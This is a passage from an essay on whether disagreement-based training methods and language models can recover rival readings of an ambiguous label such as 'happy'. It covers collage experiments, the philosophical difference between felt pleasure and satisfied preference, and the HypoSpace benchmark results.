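| 16, gradient penalty | 96.6% (94%) | 72.1% (56%) | 64.6% (53%) | 58.4% (45%) | 62% |
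| 32, gradient penalty | 95.6% (92%) | 81.8% (80%) | 69.2% (70%) | 61.1% (59%) | 75% |
| 64, gradient penalty | 95.5% (92%) | 80.9% (78%) | 70.7% (76%) | 60.8% (58%) | 76% |
| 96, gradient penalty | 95.8% (92%) | 84.7% (87%) | 71.7% (79%) | 61.7% (63%) | 80% |

If a reading counts as found when a model gets more than half the attainable gain, a set of 8 models found two of the four readings, 16 found three, and 32 or more found all four. If the cut-off is three quarters, even 96 models found only three. If it is 90%, no set found any reading except the handwritten digit. The same experiment can therefore give a coverage of 100%, 75% or 25%.

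The number of models needed is striking under any of these cut-offs. Four readings fit the labels in an obvious way, and eight models were not enough to find them. The extra models also brought less and less. Accuracy on the vehicle rose by 5.3 percentage points between 8 and 32 models, but by only 0.6 points between 32 and 96, which is less than the variation between runs. (The drop on house numbers between 8 and 16 models is probably noise too, as Teney and colleagues say, since the results for 16 models varied by about 10 points from run to run.)

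Picking the best of many models on the test data slightly inflates the scores. A model that guesses at random on 10,240 collages would average 50%, with a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the best of 96 such models would score about 51.2%. The vehicle score of 61.7% is far above that.

Some of the remaining shortfall comes from the penalty itself, which makes models somewhat worse at the features they do use. Even on the handwritten digit, the best model scored about four points below what ordinary training achieves. The models were also unevenly spread, with more relying on the handwritten digit and the clothing than on the house number and the vehicle, even in large sets. Networks can recognise the house numbers more accurately than the clothing, so the accuracy a network can reach on a feature is evidently an imperfect guide to how many models will rely on it.

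Most of the successful models did well on only one kind of picture. In the sets of 32 models, the best model for house numbers scored 79.3% on them and about 51% on vehicles. The separation was less clear for the hardest picture, where the best vehicle model also scored 56.1% on clothing.

Most standard ways of making a network less dependent on a few features did not work. With three other penalties, on the size of the gradients or outputs, accuracy stayed at chance on every picture except the handwritten digit. Dropout, which hides random parts of the input during training, did slightly better. With 32 models and the best setting, it reached 54.9% on vehicles, close to the 55.8% that eight models reached with the gradient penalty. But it reached only 54.8% on house numbers, compared with 82.1% for eight models with the gradient penalty.

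### How extra models can repeat one reading

Teney and colleagues first trained their models one after another, penalising each new model for resembling the earlier ones. This failed however many models they trained. In the collages, each new model used another pixel of the handwritten digit and never moved to a different picture. When they trained all the models at once, penalising similarity between every pair, the models also used the other three pictures.

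A long list of heads can therefore contain the same reading many times. D-BAT also trains its heads one after another, but it compares their answers, so it would treat two models as alike even if they recognise the same digit from different pixels.

### DivDis on the same collages

Lee and colleagues ran DivDis on the collages with two heads and with four. Conditions were favourable because the method had unlabelled collages in which the four pictures varied independently. Any two readings therefore conflicted in half of these collages, the mix rate that suits DivDis best. Teney and colleagues had used no unlabelled data.

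| DivDis heads | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.1% (97%) | 66.5% (42%) | 62.5% (46%) | 51.5% (8%) | 48% |
| 4 | 99.4% (99%) | 75.1% (63%) | 66.1% (59%) | 53.4% (18%) | 60% |

With four heads, DivDis found three of the four readings, counting a reading as found if it reached half the attainable gain. The fourth, the vehicle, remained close to chance. On average, DivDis did about as well as eight or 16 separate models trained with the gradient penalty. It used far fewer resources, because its four heads share all but the last layer of one small network.

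A score above chance is not enough to show that a separate reading has been recovered. In the test with two heads, the heads scored well above chance on three pictures, so at least one must have responded to more than one picture. Most likely, one head sorted by handwritten digit and the other mixed house number with clothing. Counting every score above 60% as a recovered reading would give three readings from two heads.

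Lee and colleagues stress that DivDis needs the correct number of heads, and they attribute its weaker results with two heads to the collages having four features. They could choose four because they knew how the collages were made. A user with a label like "happy" doesn't know how many heads to choose. Even with four heads, DivDis almost entirely missed one of the readings in this experiment.

The gradient penalty was also fragile. Lee and colleagues wrote their own version, with Teney's help in reproducing the original experiment. It scored 50.9% on vehicles with eight models and 60.8% with 16, compared with 55.8% and 58.4% in the original. When they doubled the width and height of the collages, sets of 8 and 16 models scored no better than about 52% on anything but the handwritten digit. The same happened on the small collages when 16 or 32 heads shared most of one network.

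DivDis did better on the larger images. With four heads, it scored 73.0% on house numbers, 69.2% on clothing and 52.7% on vehicles. Lee and colleagues give no attainable accuracies for images of that size, but these are probably higher than for the small collages because the pictures are sharper. If so, the vehicle score represents an even smaller share of the possible gain. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that up to 96 separate models did better than DivDis on the original collages. So neither method has recovered all four readings from the larger images.

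### From two heads to 64 on photographs

Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra heads help on more realistic images. They used the two datasets on which they had compared network designs and pretraining: the birds with complete correlation, and the household and office objects, which fall into 65 categories. The networks learned the objects from product photographs and clip art, then had to recognise them in ordinary photographs. For each method and dataset, they took the second-best combination of network design and pretraining and tested whether more heads could make up for not using the best one.

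The table gives the accuracy of the best head. For birds, this is worst-group accuracy.

| Test | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads | Best network, 2 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 67.7% |
| Birds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Objects, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Objects, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

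Adding more heads made no meaningful difference, and the gap to the best network remained. D-BAT's scores can't fall as heads are added, because the earlier heads stay in the set. On the birds, its third, fourth and fifth heads each scored about 45%, well below the second head.

Benoit and colleagues tried DivDis with up to 64 heads on the birds and found that even the best head became less accurate as the number of heads grew. They suspect that beyond about eight heads, training no longer optimises the disagreement term well, because the term is an average over all pairs of heads.

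The arithmetic supports this explanation. With two heads, there is only one pair, so its similarity is the whole average. With 64 heads, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs, and each head belongs to 63 of them, so only 1/32 of the average depends on any given head. In the loss as Benoit and colleagues write it, each head's error on the labelled data keeps its full weight. With more heads, the pressure on each one to differ from the others is therefore much weaker relative to the pressure to fit the labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalising the most similar pair instead of the average, but they did not test this.

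### Why more models helped in one test and not in the other

The two sets of results appear to conflict because the experiments measured different things. Teney and colleagues scored every planted reading, and their collages contained more than two. Benoit and colleagues scored only the intended reading. Their bird images contain two planted features, so a third head had no other planted reading to find, and the researchers didn't check what it had learned instead.

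The methods also respond differently to added models. Teney and colleagues sum their penalty over all pairs, so the pressure on each model to differ from the others grows with the size of the set unless the engineer lowers the penalty's weight. DivDis averages its penalty, so the pressure shrinks as models are added. Using separate networks may also matter, because the gradient penalty stopped working when the heads shared one.

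The results suggest that extra heads help when the network can learn the missing reading and training keeps the heads apart. They help little when the network lacks the features that the reading depends on. On the birds, for example, changing the pretraining worked where adding three heads did not.

There is little evidence that the methods can recover more than two readings. Benoit and colleagues built one dataset in which three rules fit the labels, to compare a simple network with ResNet18, but they trained two heads on it and scored only the intended rule. Of the image experiments described here, only the collage experiments planted more than two readings and measured the recovery of each. The pictures in the collages are tiny, and the best result used 96 models.

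### What planted cues can show about an unlisted reading

Failures on planted cues are more informative than successes because the collages make the task easy. Each reading has its own quarter of the image, predicts the label perfectly, and varies independently of the others in the test data. If a method misses the vehicle even then, there is little reason to expect it to find a reading that is just as hard to learn and also overlaps with its rivals. But a method could find the vehicle and still miss such a reading.

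The separate quarters suit the gradient penalty especially well, because models that use different pictures also use different pixels. A head that counts every smile and a head that counts only sincere ones would use mostly the same pixels, so the penalty would tend to rate them as similar even if they disagreed on every forced smile.

Planted cues could still help calibrate a method on real photographs. Suppose an engineer adds a small pattern to the photographs labelled "happy", makes it independent of everything else in the unlabelled photographs, and finds that no head learns it. If the pattern is easier to learn than the reading the engineer cares about, the heads have probably missed that reading too. But the engineer can compare the two only if someone has already thought of the reading.

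Tests on ordinary photographs avoid planted cues, but they can't measure coverage because nobody knows how many readings there are to find. Teney and colleagues trained 64 models on photographs of six activities whose usual settings changed between training and testing, such as climbing on rock and climbing on ice. With the gradient penalty, the best model's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, and eight models were enough to reach 66.8%. On tumour images from a hospital that had supplied no training labels, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method that also used unlabelled images. In both tests, at least one model or head came closer to the intended reading than ordinary training or the competing methods did, but how many readings were found is unknown.

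The same gap would remain for "happy". An engineer could plant a printed word and a coloured border in the photographs and confirm that the heads detect both. The score would be two out of two even if no head tracked whether the person felt pleasure.

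## Whether felt pleasure and satisfied preference can be told apart in the data

A head can learn felt pleasure as a separate reading only if felt pleasure and its rivals imply different labels somewhere in the data. Philosophers have long collected cases in which a person has pleasure or preference satisfaction but not both. For each case, an engineer can ask whether a classifier's inputs would reveal the difference.

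### What the two readings mean

Philosophers use "happiness" in two senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011). In the first sense, it is a state of mind, like depression or tranquillity. In the second, it is a life that goes well for the person living it, which they usually call well-being. Calling a life happy in the second sense is a value judgement. Two people could agree about everything Genghis Khan felt and still disagree about whether he had a happy life, because one thinks getting what you want is what matters and the other thinks a life of evildoing can't go well.

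Felt pleasure is a possible reading of "happy" in both "a happy face" and "a happy life", but satisfied preference suits the second phrase better because it is a possible reading only when "happy" refers to well-being.

Hedonism about well-being, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it, holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured an experience by its intensity and its duration. If v(t) is how pleasant a person's experience is at time t, with negative values for pain, then felt pleasure over a period is

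P = ∫ v(t) dt

Desire theories say that well-being consists in getting what you want. In the simplest version that covers a whole life, every fulfilled desire adds something:

S = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

Here wᵢ is how strongly the person wants thing i, and sᵢ is 1 if that thing is the case and 0 if it isn't. S doesn't depend on what the person feels or believes. *The Elements of Well-Being* counts a desire as fulfilled "whether or not the person knows" it.

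Kagan (1992), in *The limits of well-being*, describes the dispute as one about which facts make a person well off. Some theories count only pleasure and pain, some add other mental states, and some also count facts outside the mind. *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002) points out that on a hedonist view, nothing can affect your well-being after you die. On a desire theory, later events can still affect it, for example if you wanted your book to find readers and it does so after your death.

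Each definition covers several readings, because a yes/no label needs a cut-off and researchers disagree about where to put it. Hedonists have traditionally required only more pleasure than pain, while some psychologists have claimed that flourishing takes more than three times as much positive feeling as negative. Someone with twice as much positive feeling as negative would be happy by the first standard but not the second.

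A list of readings needs more than one entry for satisfied preference, because philosophers disagree about which desires count. A theory that counts only present desires implies that a furious teenager is better off shooting himself to spite his mother, if that is what he wants at that moment. Philosophers therefore moved to desires over a whole life, and some to the desires a person would have if fully informed. The informed version helps with a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and stays because he can't picture anything else. Staying satisfies the desire he has, but he might want to leave if he knew what life outside was like.

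### Life satisfaction, mood and the annotator's opinion

Life satisfaction is a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole. It differs from pleasure, since an artist can suffer constantly and still wholeheartedly affirm her life. It also differs from satisfied preference, because people can be satisfied with a life they are badly wrong about. People can also change the standards by which they judge their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis because he has come to value gratitude and fortitude, although he believes he is worse off.

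The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* disputes part of this, arguing that life satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from a type of desire theory that concerns desires for one's life as a whole. Even so, if a man is deceived about his life, a rule based on what he thinks of it will label him differently from a rule based on what is true of it.

Mood is another rival reading of "happy". Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, argues that hedonism about happiness is too inclusive, because many pleasures don't make anyone happier. Eating a cracker may be pleasant without affecting a person's mood. Haybron (2022), in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, defends the view that happiness consists largely of dispositions, such as being prone to a relaxed or cheerful mood. A disposition may not show at a given moment, so it is harder to label than a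 pleasant feeling.

The remaining rival is the annotator's opinion, which fits every label by construction, even the mistaken ones. When onlookers label photographs, felt pleasure fits the labels only as well as the onlookers can judge it. Felt pleasure is therefore usually a near-perfect rule, which Lee and colleagues allow for with their ε. If ε were zero, felt pleasure would drop off the list.

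The problem remains when people label their own states. One respondent might say "I'm happy" to mean that their experience is generally pleasant, and another to mean that they are satisfied with their life. If a dataset mixes the two, neither pleasure nor life satisfaction fits all the labels, but "what this person would say" still does. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by asking about a specific state instead of using the word "happy".

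Self-reports are still informative. They correlate with friends' reports, smiling and physiological measures, and they can show which groups are happier even if every individual answer is inaccurate. The encyclopedia compares them to bad thermometers, which may still show that Minnesota is colder than Florida. But a yes/no label depends on the absolute level of happiness, which self-reports may misstate.

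### Cases where pleasure and preference come apart

The best-known case of pleasure without a satisfied preference is Nozick's (1974) *The Experience Machine*. Neuropsychologists put you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You don't know you are in the tank. Your life is full of pleasure, but the novel doesn't exist. If you wanted to write a novel, and not merely to have the experience of writing one, your preference is unsatisfied.

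Most people say they wouldn't plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that Dan Weijers found in 2014 that 84% of participants declined, and that Hindriks and Douven found 71% in 2018 with a shorter version of the story. Philosophers long took such answers as a refutation of hedonism, but they are less sure now, partly because many participants ignore the terms of the story. About a third of those who declined in Weijers's study ignored them, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

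These doubts bear on whether hedonism is true, but they don't affect whether the two readings differ. Whichever reading is right, the two can label a life in the machine differently. The minority who would plug in matter more here. If someone wants a life in the machine, that life goes well under the satisfied-preference reading, so the label depends on what the person wants, which a picture of someone in a tank doesn't show.

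*Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers, 2017) summarises a thought experiment by Shelly Kagan that involves no science fiction. Two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, successful businesses and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the business was about to fail. Their experiences were identical, so they had the same amount of pleasure, but only one had what he wanted.

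Weijers doubts that so much deception could go unnoticed. The wife's hugs would be less tender, for instance, and the man's experience would be a little worse. If that is right, pleasure and preference satisfaction both fall, and the case separates them less cleanly than it seems to.

Suppose we learn that the wife and friends of a happy man named Ned secretly hate him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can still call Ned happy and withdraw only the conclusion that he is doing well. An annotator asked whether Ned is "happy" would probably judge by felt pleasure, while one asked whether his life is going well might judge by satisfied preference. The wording of the instructions could therefore favour one reading before any training starts.

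A wish can also come true without the person finding out. Suppose a father wants above all that his daughter survive a war. She does, but he dies before the news arrives. His preference is satisfied, but he feels only dread. Some desire theorists would not count this as making his life better. Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* describes a Success Theory that counts only preferences about one's own life, and it isn't obvious whether the father's preference is about his own life or only his daughter's.

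People can also want something without enjoying it, which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls wanting without liking. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that causes a very strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it gives no pleasure, though going without it hurts. An addict with a steady supply satisfies a strong desire every day, which raises S but not P. A version of the desire theory that gives priority to preferences about one's life as a whole can avoid this result, because most people would rather not be addicts.

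### Where the two readings overlap

Some definitions of pleasure build preference into it. In 1989, Nozick called a feeling pleasurable if a person desires it at least partly for its own felt qualities, so every pleasure satisfies a desire. Parfit uses "Preference-Hedonism" for a theory that counts only preferences about the parts of life a person can detect by introspection. If I strongly want not to be deceived, my preference is fulfilled under this theory as long as I believe I'm not being deceived, whereas under the Success Theory that belief must be true.

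The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if someone's desires concern only their own mental states, a desire theory becomes indistinguishable from a theory about mental states, so no example involving that person will separate the two.

For most people, felt pleasure and satisfied preference overlap a lot but not completely. In the data behind *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, 97% of people would ideally be happy rather than unhappy, so feeling good satisfies at least one of their preferences. But people usually also want things outside their own minds, such as a faithful partner, and those wishes can go unmet without their noticing.

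A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that only pleasant experiences make a life good, but disagree about whether those experiences are good because they are pleasant or because people want them. A reading is a rule for assigning a label, and this disagreement doesn't change which labels they would assign, so they share one reading. A method that fails to separate their views therefore hasn't missed a reading.

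### How often choice and happiness differ

Thought experiments can show that two readings differ, but not how often they differ in ordinary life. The closest measurement comes from *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), which surveyed 2,699 people drawn from patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. One question offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 with six. Respondents said which they thought would make them happier and which they thought they would choose.

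On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time. The rate varied widely between decisions, as these examples show.

| First option or second option | Respondents | Answers match | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
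| More sleep or more income | Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Selective college or sociable college | Cornell students | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Career that follows a passion or practical career | Cornell students | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange | Cornell students | 95% | 3% | 2% |

(The Cornell figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.)

The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method, since only enjoyment should matter there. In all seven decisions that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain choices, but predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor. It explained 38% of the variation in the students' choices, while eleven other aspects of life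 together explained 21%. Adding those aspects to predicted happiness raised the share explained only from 38% to 41%.

If the unlabelled data consisted of decisions like these, the mix rate would be about 17%. Conflicts would be easy to find, since a random sample of 17 decisions would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But DivDis would penalise the correct pair of heads by about 0.34 bits, assuming that each reading favours each option half the time. ACE would make errors because the conflicts are lopsided. Among 100 students deciding between sleep and income, about 23 conflicts go one way and one goes the other. With a bound of 10%, ACE looks for five of each kind, so four of the five entries in one list would be wrong. The variant with a single list would suit this case better.

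The 17% is only a rough stand-in for the difference between felt pleasure and satisfied preference. People made hypothetical choices and predicted their happiness, so both answers describe what they expect. Benjamin and colleagues chose some of the early scenarios because happiness might not be the only consideration, which probably raises the rate of conflict. Asking the same person both questions may raise it too. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when separate groups answered them.

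The study also misses conflicts that arise from false beliefs. Whether a preference is satisfied depends on the facts, and none of the scenarios involves a fact hidden from the person deciding. The survey measures how often people want something other than what they expect to make them happiest, but not how often they lack something they believe they have, as the deceived businessman does.

Life satisfaction seems to lie between felt pleasure and satisfied preference. In the Denver survey, the answers conflicted 11% of the time when the question was about life satisfaction and 17% when it was about happiness. Studies of income also suggest this. In a global sample cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, household income correlated at 0.44 with how people rated their lives but only 0.17 with positive feelings.

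If pleasure and preference conflict in 17% of cases, the chance that 100 random labelled cases contain no conflict is less than one in 100 million. The two readings could not both fit all the labels if the labeller knew the facts. Complete correlation between them is therefore likely only when the labellers can't see the difference or when someone has selected the examples.

### Three conditions for recovering the difference

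Disagreement training can produce one head for felt pleasure and another for satisfied preference only if the input contains some information that distinguishes them, the unlabelled data include cases where the two readings conflict, and training finds both readings before all the heads are used.

A portrait of the deceived businessman does not meet the requirement for a trace. He and his undeceived counterpart are stipulated to feel exactly the same at every moment, so nothing in their minds would make their faces differ. If the two photographs are otherwise alike, any classifier must give them the same label, because a classifier is a function of its input. Weijers's objection doesn't help much, because if the deception does change the man's expression, it does so by making him feel worse, and a head could detect that as a loss of pleasure.

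A wider photograph might include evidence from outside the man's mind, such as his wife looking away from him. Weak evidence of this kind is rarely enough to change a yes/no answer. Suppose that one smiling husband in ten is deceived, and that the wife looks away in 30% of the photographs of deceived husbands and 10% of the others. When she looks away, the chance that he is deceived is

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%

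Even with the clue, the best guess is that the husband has what he wants. The clue would change that guess only if it were more than nine times as common among deceived husbands as among the others. Although the two readings give different labels to one man in ten, the best possible classifiers for them give the same label to every photograph.

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE cannot use even a clear trace if the unlabelled data contain no cases where the two readings conflict. Two heads that had each learned a different reading would make the same predictions on those data, so the disagreement term would push them apart. The gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues is a partial exception because it needs no unlabelled data, but it still needs a trace in the input.

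Simplicity bias concerns only whether training reaches a reading in time, as do most of the remedies that researchers have tested, including extra heads and pretraining. These remedies can help when a reading is visible in the data but hard for the network to learn, like the vehicle in the collages. They can't help with the businessman's portrait, because the pixels are identical for two men and every head, however many are added, will therefore give both men the same label.

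The cases differ in how they fail.

| Case | Trace in a portrait | Trace in an account by someone who knows the facts | Presence in ordinary unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | The tank, but not what the person wanted | Yes | Only in fiction and philosophy |
| Deceived businessman | None | Yes | Real cases, mostly unrecorded |
| Wish fulfilled without the person knowing | None | Yes | Real cases, mostly unrecorded |
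| Drug wanted but not enjoyed | Possibly signs of addiction | Yes | Real cases, some of them recorded |

Addiction looks like the most promising case for a method that has to work with real data, because people document it and it affects behaviour that others can observe.

### Seven lives and five readings

A small invented dataset shows how the conditions interact. Each person below has a short life story that states the facts. The labelled data contain only Ana, marked happy, and Ben, marked not happy. Dora and Fay are based on examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The last column gives the opinion of an annotator who sees only a portrait and judges by the smile.

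| Life story | Felt pleasure | Satisfied preference | Life satisfaction | Mood | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana enjoys her days, has what she wants, and smiles | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben is miserable, has little that he wants, and doesn't smile | no | no | no | no | no |
| Carl is cheerful, but his family and business partner deceive him | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dora suffers constantly, has painted the pictures she wanted to paint, and affirms her life | no | yes | yes | no | no |
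| Emil is in despair over his daughter, who is safe, as he wished | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Fay lacks what she wants and is deeply distressed, but mostly enjoys herself by keeping busy | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Gita enjoys her life and has what she wants, but her face is paralysed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

All five readings fit both labels, but no two of them agree on all five unlabelled stories. Felt pleasure and satisfied preference disagree on four of those stories. If the heads receive the stories, the first two conditions hold, and the only remaining question is whether training reaches each reading.

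Now replace the stories with portraits that differ only in whether the person smiles. Carl and Fay look like Ana, so every head that fits the labels has to call them happy. Dora, Emil and Gita look like Ben, so every head has to call them unhappy. Each head then reproduces the annotator's column, however many heads there are and whatever loss the engineer uses. Five readings have become one. (Real portraits would differ in other ways, such as lighting, and heads could disagree about those, but that wouldn't bring the missing readings back.)

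Removing stories has a similar effect. Without Fay, felt pleasure and mood give the same answers. The same happens to felt pleasure and the annotator's opinion without Gita, and to life satisfaction and mood without Dora. Only one unusual life separates each pair. In a collection that also contained 95 people like Ana and Ben, felt pleasure and the annotator's opinion would conflict in one case in 100.

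Someone who already knows which unusual lives to add may find it easier to label one of them. If a person reads Carl's story and marks him as not happy, satisfied preference is the only one of the five readings left. Marking him as happy rules out only satisfied preference. One well-chosen label can be more useful than a set of heads when someone has already noticed the distinction, but the method is more useful when a large collection contains conflicts that nobody has noticed.

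### What written accounts add

The argument so far applies most strongly to photographs. Text can record far more of the difference between felt pleasure and satisfied preference. It can include what a person wants, whether that want is satisfied and how the person feels, while a portrait can show at most a sign of the feeling. Stories, biographies and philosophical examples also describe hidden deceptions, which candid photographs never identify as deceptions. Training on text might therefore meet both the requirement for a trace and the requirement for conflicting cases.

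Weijers's replacement for the deceived businessman is an example. Jenny, a committed atheist, loves discussing the arguments against religion with her husband Fred. Fred secretly becomes religious but keeps up the conversations for her sake. His new faith also makes him a more attentive husband, so Jenny is happier than she would otherwise have been, and she never finds out. Weijers compares her with a second Jenny, whose husband never converts and whose marriage is less happy.

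He designed the comparison so that readers have to give something up whichever life they choose. In the original case, the undeceived businessman has everything the deceived one has, plus the truth. A reader who thinks there is even a small chance that truth matters should prefer his life, so the preference shows very little about how much truth matters. The same would apply to choosing stories to label. A story that trades pleasure against truth shows more about which reading the labeller has in mind than a story in which one life is at least as good as the other in every respect.

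But even this detailed story doesn't settle how well Jenny's preferences are satisfied. It describes at length what she enjoys, but not how much she wants her husband to be honest with her. On this reading, the deceived Jenny fares worse if she cares more about his honesty than about a happy marriage, and better if she cares less about it. The story gives most of the facts the formula needs, but not the weights.

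Text also helps only when the writer knows more than the subject. Carl's diary would describe a loving family and an honest partner, so it would be no better than his portrait at revealing that he is wrong. Reviews, survey answers and social media posts are mostly written by people about themselves, so they can contain a lot about what those people want and feel but leave out the facts that others hide from them.

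A head could also rely on surface features here. Stories about deception tend to contain words such as "secretly" and "unaware". A head that answered "not happy" whenever one of them appeared would give the same answer as the satisfied-preference reading on Carl's story, but it would mislabel a man whose friends are secretly planning his birthday party. Telling the two rules apart requires unlabelled stories in which the secret is pleasant, just as separating the smile from the printed word requires faces with the wrong caption.

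Human labels for stories about deception are hard to interpret. Weijers argues that readers can't ignore the deception once they know about it, even when told that the victim never feels its effects. If so, some annotators will mark the deceived Jenny as less happy because the story makes them uncomfortable. Those labels would still fit the annotators' opinions exactly, but they wouldn't exactly fit either felt pleasure or satisfied preference.

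Armstrong was more hopeful, telling AXRP that the literal reading of his videos of happy people might be relatively easy to rule out, leaving a candidate close to what people want. But ruling out the annotator's opinion in the table of seven lives still leaves felt pleasure, satisfied preference, life satisfaction and mood as candidates for "happy", and a good model of people would contain all four.

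## Whether language models list more readings

A language model asked what "happy" could mean will name pleasure and preference satisfaction within a few lines. Its training text contains a great deal of writing about both, so it doesn't need to learn them from photographs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), for instance, lists the usual theories of welfare: hedonism, desire satisfaction, and the possession of objectively valuable things. A program that can reproduce this list seems to give in seconds readings that disagreement training may never recover.

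Asking for readings in words solves the problem only if the list is nearly complete and someone can turn each entry into a classifier that labels hard cases correctly. Researchers have tested both steps, but on concepts other than happiness.

### Puzzles with an answer key

HypoSpace, the puzzle benchmark Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how much of a known list a language model can produce. Besides the puzzles about stacks of blocks and inherited traits, it has one about cause and effect. The prompt describes which parts of a small system react when someone disturbs one part, and the language model has to explain the reactions by proposing arrows between the parts.

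The model makes as many proposals as there are valid answers. Besides recovery, the benchmark scores the share of proposals that fit the observations (validity) and the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal (uniqueness). On the hardest cause-and-effect puzzles, GPT-4o would have looked fairly good on validity alone, at 73%, but only 23% of its proposals were new, and it recovered just 7% of the valid answers.

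The table gives recovery in percent at three levels of difficulty, from easiest to hardest.

| Model | Cause and effect | Stacks of blocks | Inherited traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 / 98.8 | 100 / 72.3 / 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 / 95.1 | 100 / 72.3 / 47.4 |
| Grok-4 | 100 / 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 100 / 99.8 | 89.3 / 50.8 / 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2 / 92.5 / 79.5 | 96.3 / 98.9 / 85.2 | 82.9 / 53.9 / 36.0 |
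| Claude Opus 4 | 77.5 / 65.4 / 51.1 | 100 / 78.1 / 48.7 | 69.9 / 48.4 / 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 / 38.3 / 6.7 | 59.3 / 30.7 / 14.3 | 38.1 / 27.3 / 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.0 / 17.6 / 2.3 | 18.5 / 8.9 / 6.0 | 29.0 / 14.9 / 11.0 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024 and the rest from 2025, so current models may do much better. The best of the tested models already found nearly all of the 27 arrangements in the hardest block puzzles. Chen and colleagues then gave the top three models larger puzzles, with 160 valid answers for cause and effect and 125 for blocks. Every proposal was still valid, but the models repeated themselves, so the share of valid answers they found fell to between 58% and 79%.

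This is encouraging for the approach, because a list of readings that a person could usefully compare would have closer to 27 entries than 160. But a model that has learned the simple rule that generates every arrangement of blocks can work through the cases in order, and no such rule exists for the meanings of "happy".

### Short formulas and synonyms

Most models did worst on the puzzle about inherited traits, where the answers are logical formulas. At the highest level, at least 96% of each model's valid formulas used three logical operators or fewer, and all seven models recovered 0% of the formulas with four or five. This skew toward short formulas looks like the simplicity bias of image classifiers.

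Much of the loss may be harmless, though. Each of the two parents either has the trait or lacks it, which gives four combinations and only 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Most long formulas therefore give the same answers as a shorter one and add no new reading.

One puzzle had a single observation, which settles one of the four combinations and leaves 2³ = 8 possible rules. Chen and colleagues counted 40 valid formulas, so most of them must be rewordings of one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 formulas and Grok-4 found 22, and either set could contain all eight rules.

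GPT-4o found nine of the 40, and its answer ended with a statement that the list was complete. This false claim is more troubling than the missing synonyms, because a user who asks for the meanings of "happy" has no answer key to check it against.

### How many answers repeated draws can find

Chen and colleagues' bound for repeated draws, K + N(1 − α), applies to both language models and repeated training. It comes from summing, over all valid answers, the chance 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ that an answer appears at least once in N draws, where p is that answer's probability on a single draw. Dividing the sum by the number of valid answers gives the expected recovery.

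Each of the K favourites adds at most 1 to the sum. Any other answer, with probability p, adds at most N × p. The probabilities of these other answers total 1 − α, so together they add at most N(1 − α).

If three answers have 99% of the probability, 100 draws yield at most 4 different answers on average (3 + 1), and 1,000 draws yield at most 13 (3 + 10). If there are 50 valid answers, 1,000 draws would recover at most 26% of them on average. An answer with a probability of zero never appears.

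The formula assumes that the draws are independent. Disagreement training deliberately breaks this assumption, and HypoSpace also breaks it because each prompt contains the model's earlier proposals. If a model with no memory chose evenly among 27 arrangements, 27 draws would recover 1 − (26/27)²⁷ ≈ 64% of them on average, and uneven odds would lower the figure. GPT-5 recovered 98.8%, so the record of earlier proposals helped. On the larger puzzles, choosing evenly without memory would recover about 63%. The models had their earlier proposals and still recovered about the same share, some a little more and one a little less.

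### What other prompts and settings gain

A model that isn't asked for alternatives usually settles on one reading. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models on building instructions that left out a detail. When the speaker relied on context, the models chose the contextually plausible reading in 89% to 98% of cases. They still leaned towards it when the speaker meant everything literally.

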